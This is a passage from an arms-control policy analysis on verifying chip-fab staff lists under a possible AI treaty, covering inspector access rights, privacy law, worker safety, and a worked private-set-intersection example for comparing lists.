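Baker and colleagues propose showing employees their employer's declarations in private, so that they can point out anything that conflicts with what they know. A technician might see that the staff list still includes a colleague nobody has seen since March. If 150 diverted engineers each had ten close colleagues, up to 1,500 people could contradict the list. The state would need to tell them the same story it told inspectors, for example that the missing engineers were on a long training course.

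Baker and colleagues caution that personnel checks have limits, since a state could restrict the scheme to a small, carefully vetted group under surveillance. They also expect the checks to become less effective if AI systems take over more of the work, because fewer people would know about a violation. They are writing about AI development, but greater automation in a secret fab would have the same effect.

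Iraq's nuclear programme is a good reason to doubt estimates of disclosure based on the number of people involved. Even at a 0.1 percent yearly chance of disclosure per person, the 7,000 scientists Davis and Kay estimated should have produced about seven disclosures a year. Intelligence agencies may have received some, but according to Kay, the first IAEA team to enter Iraq after the 1991 war found nothing.

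Kay credits luck with the breakthrough. As the first team was leaving, an American analyst noticed in satellite photographs that Iraqis were digging up large objects they had buried beside the Tuwaitha research centre. He happened to have examined pictures of a bombed site outside Baghdad, which nobody had identified as nuclear, and remembered seeing the same unusual shapes there.

Iraq falsely declared that it had developed centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium, at Tuwaitha. The IAEA had long believed that the work took place in Rashdiya, a northern suburb of Baghdad, but did not report confirmation until 1995. By then, Iraq had undergone four years of inspections under rules far more intrusive than a negotiated treaty would probably allow. A staff list that places an engineer at the wrong fab is the same kind of false statement.

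By late January 2003, inspectors had asked 11 Iraqi specialists for private interviews in Baghdad. All of them insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at the government's monitoring directorate. They may have had nothing to reveal, but their refusals show that a right to interview people is of little use if those people are afraid to be alone with an inspector.

Some people talked to reporters about Shenzhen, but only after the prototype was running. Like the Soviet biological weapons programme, these cases show that large workforces can keep a secret long enough to do serious work. But we can't use them to reliably estimate how often secrecy succeeds, because any programme that is still hidden is missing from the sample.

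### People who were never on the list

Even a perfect audit would leave one group of workers out. Suppose a secret fab has S experienced staff, of whom D are on the staff lists of declared plants and U are not:

S = D + U

The audit can limit only D. If inspectors repeatedly met all 30,000 people listed at ten declared plants, made no mistakes and found everyone doing their listed job, D would be zero, but U could still be 150 or 1,500.

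U could include retired engineers, specialists who return from abroad and new graduates, all of whom Reuters describes at the Shenzhen laboratory. It could also include military engineers. In many countries the armed forces have their own pay and pension systems, so an honest civilian registry would also leave these engineers out.

Ordinary turnover could supply many more workers for a secret fab. Ten plants with 3,000 staff each would lose 3,000 people a year at 10% turnover. A secret fab that needed 150 experienced staff could take one in twenty of those leavers, and no list would contain a false entry for current staff. Inspectors can ask where leavers went next, but the state may control the registry that records this. Comparing two lists to estimate the number of hidden workers would not help either if the state had kept the same people off both.

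Closing or destroying a chip plant would not remove its engineers as a source of staff. After inspectors had uncovered Iraq's nuclear equipment, Kay warned in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Sleuth Credits Allied Data on Iraq* that the people who had run the programme still had the know-how. Engineers from a closed fab would also keep their know-how, although it would become less useful as machines and processes changed.

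Nuclear inspections at Tuwaitha, Iraq, in 1991 showed the limits of checking a declaration. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) reports that inspectors quickly located most of the nuclear material already under the agency's monitoring. Iraqi staff helped them measure it and readily showed them the farmland pits where Iraq had buried some of it during the bombing. The inspectors accounted for nearly all the known material while equipment from the secret enrichment programme lay buried just beside the site.

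## Access rights, privacy and trade secrets

Inspectors can check payroll, registries, badge logs and people only if they are allowed to see the records and meet the staff. No treaty in force gives foreign inspectors all the routine access they would need, and the host state's own laws may forbid much of it. A state also has a legitimate reason to refuse, because a list of everyone who can run its fabs would be valuable to its rivals.

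### What an agreement would have to grant

Inspectors would need the declared staff list with real names, along with payroll registers, bank payment files and badge logs to check it against. Each company that legally employs people at the plant, including dispatch agencies and equipment vendors, would have to open its records.

Inspectors would also need to enter without notice on any shift, watch the exits during a headcount, and talk to staff with no official in the room. They should be able to keep copies of records, because a plant can't quietly revise an old register if the inspectorate has a copy.

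Access to national registries is the most sensitive issue because a social-insurance registry covers most of the population. An agreement could limit inspectors to two searches, one listing everyone insured through the employers at a declared plant and the other tracking people who had left. These searches would reveal far less than access to the whole registry, but a foreign body would still learn where private citizens went to work next.

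### What inspectors may do under existing texts

The IAEA's 1997 model Additional Protocol deals mainly with places, materials and equipment. States declare buildings, mines, exports and ten-year plans, but not staff. The nearest provision lets the agency ask for the identity of the "person or entity" doing work outside a nuclear site if it thinks the work may be connected with the site, and the answer may be only a company's name.

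Besides giving notice, the agency must state its reasons in writing and, unless the state agrees otherwise, visit during regular working hours. Under that rule, fab inspectors could not count a night crew until it rotated to days. The protocol also bars the agency from verifying declarations "mechanistically or systematically", but inspectors would have to check a staff list that way. Permitted activities include visual observation, sampling and counting nuclear material, but not interviews.

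Chemical weapons inspectors have wider rights to documents. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, they may inspect any records they consider relevant to their mission, and they give the state a list of the copies they take away. They may also interview anyone who works at the facility, but only with representatives of the state present, who can object to questions as irrelevant. Staff are unlikely to mention a colleague's long absence in front of those representatives.

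A member of the convention can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state may then use managed access, which includes removing sensitive papers, covering equipment, logging off computers and asking inspectors to choose a limited number of rooms at random. Covering equipment would hardly affect a headcount, but logging off computers would be a bigger problem because they hold the badge log and the evidence of an engineer's recent work.

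*CWC Clarification Procedures*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the American procedures for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team reaches the country. If the plant does not consent within four hours of receiving its own notice, officials seek a criminal warrant. An inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless both sides extend it. The fastest count of all four crews takes about 30 hours and would fit within that limit, but a count begun at the start of a roster block would take almost five days. According to BIS's undated *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*, no country had yet undergone a challenge inspection, so these rules had been used only in rehearsals.

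A state can also narrow inspectors' rights when it writes a treaty into its own law. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, chemical inspections do not extend to personnel data, or to people entering and leaving the plant, "unless required by the Convention". The second exclusion would stop inspectors checking people at the exits during a headcount. For IAEA visits, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Complementary Access* (2008) bars access to personnel data unless the leader of the American host team decides that it is appropriate and necessary. An agreement on fabs should therefore explicitly cover staff records and exits, because if it promised only "relevant records", each state could decide that a payroll wasn't relevant.

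Resolution 1441, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), went much further. It gave inspectors the right to the names of everyone who worked, or had worked, in Iraq's weapons programmes. They could also see any records they wished, interview people privately inside or outside Iraq, help interviewees' families leave, and take documents out of the country. The resolution doesn't mention insurance files, but a right to any records is broad enough to include them.

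Foreign inspectors have had a legal claim to a workforce's insurance records at least once, in Iraq. The Security Council imposed these terms on Iraq alone, using its power to bind a government without its agreement, and warned of "serious consequences" if Iraq refused. No state would be likely to accept such terms in a negotiation. Even under this threat, Iraq supplied an incomplete list of names, and the first specialists whom inspectors asked for private interviews refused to meet them alone, though some later agreed.

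Ordinary labour inspectors hold the access rights closest to those a fab check needs. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, set out these rights in Article 12 of its *Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce* (1947). Inspectors may enter a workplace without notice at any hour of the day or night, question staff alone, and demand and copy the registers that national law requires on conditions of work. They need not announce themselves on arrival if doing so might spoil the inspection.

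However, these inspectors are officials of the country where they inspect workplaces. By May 2016, 145 countries had ratified the convention, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, but China and the United States had not. Foreign inspectors could perhaps accompany national ones and rely on their powers. That might work against a dishonest plant manager, but a government hiding a fab could choose which officials took part and decide what they asked for.

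| | IAEA Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | Resolution 1441 | ILO Convention 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose inspectors | International | International | International | National |
| Notice | 24 hours, or two if already on site | At least 12 hours for a challenge inspection | None | None |
| Names of staff | Not declared | Only in records that inspectors consider relevant | All current and former programme personnel | In registers required by labour law |
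| Private interviews | Not among the listed activities | No, state representatives attend | Yes | Yes |
| Insurance records of a whole workforce | No | No express right | Arguably, for one state | Only if national law gives access |

### Laws that protect the records

A state willing to comply might still have to change its laws first. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists respect for privacy rights and reluctance to pass new legislation among the pressures that shaped nuclear inspections. The legal difficulty of sharing staff records varies by country.

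In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers records about any identifiable person and restricts sending them to other countries or to international organisations. Public bodies can transfer these records under a treaty or other binding agreement with suitable safeguards, including rights that the people concerned can enforce. The regulation also permits transfers for important reasons of public interest that EU or national law recognises, although regulators don't want this to become the usual basis for routine transfers.

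A treaty that gives inspectors access to personal data can still fail in court. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice found that the Union could not conclude a draft agreement with Canada on airline passengers' data as written, because parts of it went beyond what was strictly necessary. Some payroll tests for ghost employees might fail on the same ground, because they check for union dues and sick leave, and the GDPR gives special protection to information about union membership and health. It gives similar protection to face scans used for identification, which inspector-run gates would depend on. The plant could reduce the intrusion by replacing some details with a yes or a no. For example, an inspector needs to know only whether an employee has voluntary deductions, not which union the employee belongs to.

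China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 fairly clearly allows the terms of an international agreement to govern transfers abroad. But that law and the Data Security Law of the same year forbid organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Whether an arms inspectorate counts as such a body is open to argument. The agreement should settle the point and grant approval in advance, since each request could otherwise wait weeks for approval.

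China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, is a harder obstacle. It covers secrets in science, technology and the economy as well as defence, and disclosure to foreigners requires approval under state rules, with no general exemption for treaties. The government could approve disclosure of the staff lists or declassify them, but it could also sign the agreement and later classify the staff records for one building. The agreement could guard against this by letting a government restrict where and how inspectors see a secret record, for example only in a guarded room, but not withhold it.

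In the United States, section 6103 of the tax code (26 U.S.C. 6103) makes tax returns and the information in them confidential, and an official who wilfully discloses them without authority commits a felony. The section's exception for treaties covers agreements on exchanging tax information, which a chip agreement is not. Congress would have to add an exception, or each employee would have to consent. Consent from 3,000 people is possible, but some would refuse for ordinary privacy reasons, and others would sign only because their employer asked them to.

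Section 6103 applies to information that the tax authorities hold, so a company can still hand over its own payroll register. But without a new exception or consent, inspectors would have no official wage records to check it against.

The U.S. Code's chemical weapons rules treat personnel data as confidential business information. The *Freedom of Information Act exemption for certain Convention information* keeps such information from the public but requires officials to give it to the convention's inspectorate where the convention calls for it. A chip-plant agreement could apply the same rule to tax and insurance records.

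### A list of people to recruit or threaten

The security objection would remain even if all these laws changed. A declared staff list would be very useful to a foreign recruiter because it would contain each person's speciality, seniority and place of work. Chinese companies have allegedly set up fronts in Taiwan to hire chip engineers, but they still had to find the engineers. An intelligence service could also use the list to choose people to bribe or blackmail, especially if it had stolen bank data that showed who was in debt.

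A state couldn't rely on the inspectorate to keep the staff list from intelligence services. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the coalition accommodates states' own information gathering and gives particular support to independent verification by the United States and China. That may be sensible for locating chips, but it would also make it easier for the agencies most interested in misusing the staff list to obtain it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal risks leaking sensitive information.

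States do sometimes disclose very sensitive information. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Disclosing the identities of engineers carries a risk that disclosing base locations does not, because a rival could use the information to hire them away with better pay.

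Job titles would also reveal what a plant can do. If a staff list showed 60 lithography engineers in March and 90 in September, a competitor would guess that the plant was installing more machines. If the number of people investigating failed chips doubled, the competitor might suspect trouble with a new process and cut its prices to win the plant's customers. The host state could insist on vague titles such as "engineer", but those would also help it hide the departure of senior staff. A compromise would be to list only whether each person belongs to a group with scarce skills, and to show inspectors the exact jobs of the people they select.

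The danger to workers can be physical. Between 2010 and 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists and engineers, most of them linked to the country's nuclear programme. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of leaking names but published no proof. In 2007, the Security Council had named two other Iranian scientists, Fereydoon Abbasi and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, on a public sanctions list. Attackers wounded Abbasi in 2010 and killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020. Whoever planned the attacks probably had better sources than a sanctions list, so these cases don't show that the listing endangered the two men, but an engineer asked to put his name, photograph and shift on a list for foreigners would still worry.

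A more ordinary risk is that workers are refused visas. Scher and colleagues list visa bans as one way to enforce their agreement, and a government that suspected a plant of breaking it could use the plant's staff list to choose whom to ban.

Workers may also have reason to fear their own government. An engineer who talks to inspectors alone could be suspected of spying, whatever he said. The agreement should forbid prosecution for answering inspectors' questions, though a host state could still punish people in less visible ways. Choosing interviewees at random would help, because being interviewed would not suggest that a worker had asked to speak. The ILO convention sensibly requires inspectors to keep the source of any complaint secret and bars them from even hinting to the employer that a complaint prompted the visit.

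The inspectorate could also limit its own access. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement restricts detailed information to the Board of Governors and staff who need it for their duties. Governments sit on that board, so a fab inspectorate should not pass employees' names above the inspection team. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state reject proposed inspectors in advance, but the state cannot remove them from a team once it has been notified of an inspection. A similar rule for fabs would keep out suspected intelligence officers, but a state might also use it to reject everyone who had worked in a fab and could therefore tell an engineer from a stand-in.

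### Reading rooms and pseudonyms

The simplest technical protection is to keep the records in the host state. Inspectors would work in a reading room at the plant or in a government office, on a computer with no network connection, and leave with only their totals and a list of discrepancies. American rules for IAEA visits are similar. The location must give inspectors a suitable place to review its supporting documents, and under the Code of Federal Regulations they cannot take away any document or photograph without the host team's consent.

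A reading room can't stop an inspector from memorising names, but thirty remembered names would do much less harm than a stolen file of 3,000. The greater risk for the inspectorate is that the state tailors what appears on the screen. If the plant has sent the inspectorate a hash of each quarter's records, inspectors can recompute it in the room and confirm that the file hasn't changed. Inspectors should bring the computer and leave it in the room under both sides' seals.

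The state may also watch which files inspectors open, and so learn whom they suspect. Inspectors can hide this by requesting more files than they need. If they mix the files of 15 suspects with those of 285 people chosen at random, any one file has only a 5 percent chance of belonging to a suspect, provided the 15 don't stand out by department or grade.

Pseudonyms would let inspectors do some of the work outside the room. The plant would replace each name with a code such as P-0417 and use the same code in the payroll, the insurance extract and the badge log. Inspectors could then confirm that P-0417 had wages, contributions and regular night shifts without knowing the worker's identity. The table linking codes to names would stay in a safe with two locks, one controlled by each side. Inspectors would look up a name only for a worker they had selected for a face-to-face check.

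The codes do not fully conceal workers' identities. If only one senior etch engineer joined the plant in March 2019, anyone who knows that can identify him from the job and starting date. EU law would also still treat the coded file as personal data when held by anyone who could obtain the table linking codes to names. Inspectors also learn more names with each check. If they draw a fresh random sample of 200 from 3,000 people each quarter, they will have learned the names of about 24 percent of the staff after one year and 56 percent after three.

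Because the plant assigns the codes, it could also give one engineer two of them and present him at two interviews as two people. To catch this, inspectors would need to compare the photographs of everyone they met. They should also take a hash of the table linking codes to people at the start, so that the plant couldn't later move a code from an absent engineer to an available one unnoticed.

Even with these weaknesses, codes and reading rooms might be an acceptable first step. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones.

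### Comparing two lists without exchanging them

Reading rooms and pseudonyms work for records that the host state already holds. They are less suited to comparing the host state's staff list with an independent record from abroad, such as a foreign vendor's list of the engineers it has trained. The vendor may not want to show its customers' names to the host state, and the host state won't want to send out its staff list.

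An obvious idea is for both sides to hash the identity numbers on their lists and compare the hashes. It fails because there are too few possible numbers. A Chinese identity number has 18 digits, but six are an area code, eight are a date of birth, three are a serial number, and the last is a check digit that follows from the others. With about 3,000 area codes, 50 years of birthdays and 1,000 serial numbers, there are roughly 55 billion possible numbers for people of working age:

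3,000 × 18,250 × 1,000 ≈ 55 billion

A computer that tries a billion ID numbers a second could hash every possible number in under a minute and match each hash on the list to its number. American social-security numbers have nine digits, so there are fewer than a billion, and the same computer would need about a second.

Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing protects a list from outsiders. But both sides must use the same secret for their hashes of the same person to match, so either side could hash every possible ID number with it and decode the other's list.

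Private set intersection avoids this by giving each side its own secret. Two parties compare their lists and learn only which entries they share and, usually, how long the other's list is. Web browsers use related methods to check whether a password is in a collection of stolen ones without revealing the password.

One common version relies on the fact that powers can be applied in any order. For example, raising a number to the power 3 and then to the power 5 gives the same result as raising it to the power 5 first. This is still true if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and with very large numbers nobody knows a practical way to find the secret power from the remainder.

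Suppose the plant's list has Chen, Lin and Wu, and the inspectors hold a vendor's list with Lin, Wu and Zhao. Both sides use a public rule to turn each identity number into a starting number. The plant picks 3 as its secret power, the inspectors pick 5, and both keep only remainders after dividing by 47.

| Person | On whose list | Starting number | After its owner's secret power | After both powers |
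|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Plant | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Lin | Plant | 6 | 28 | 2 |
| Wu | Plant | 17 | 25 | 12 |
| Lin | Inspectorate | 6 | 21 | 2 |
| Wu | Inspectorate | 17 | 34 | 12 |
| Zhao | Inspectorate | 8 | 9 | 24 |

The plant sends 14, 28 and 25 in shuffled order, and the inspectorate raises each to the power 5, which gives 3, 2 and 12. The inspectorate sends 21, 34 and 9, and the plant raises each to the power 3 and returns the results in the same order: 2, 12 and 24. The inspectorate sees that its results for Lin and Wu, 2 and 12, match two of the plant's, and that Zhao's 24 matches none. It knows that the plant has a third employee but cannot tell that it is Chen. The plant learns only that the inspectorate had three names. If both sides want the result, the inspectorate can return the results for the plant's numbers in the order the numbers arrived.

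With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret powers by trial and error. Real systems prevent this by using numbers hundreds of digits long or an equivalent method, and an ordinary computer can still compare lists of a few thousand names quickly.

Zhao is the useful result for inspectors because he has the skills to run a vendor's machine but isn't on the plant's list. He may have retired or moved to a competitor, so inspectors would have to ask the host state about him, which would mean disclosing that one name.

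The inspectorate could abuse the method by entering every chip engineer it could find in patents and on social media to learn which of them worked at the plant. The agreement should cap the length of the inspectorate's list and require the inspectorate to show, if challenged, that each name came from an agreed source. The plant could also cheat by listing former employees as current staff. This would make its list longer than the declared total unless it left out the same number of current staff, whom inspectors might then look for.

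A more routine problem is that a typing error in an identity number causes a false mismatch, because the comparison recognizes only exact matches. In ordinary record linkage a clerk can settle doubtful pairs, but here neither side can see the other's entries, so they would have to reveal some names to find out which mismatches were mistakes.

Private set intersection also cannot distinguish a false entry from a true one. If Wu left for a secret fab in March and the plant kept him on its staff list, his value of 12 would still match the vendor's. Inspectors would have to ask to meet him to find out that he had left.
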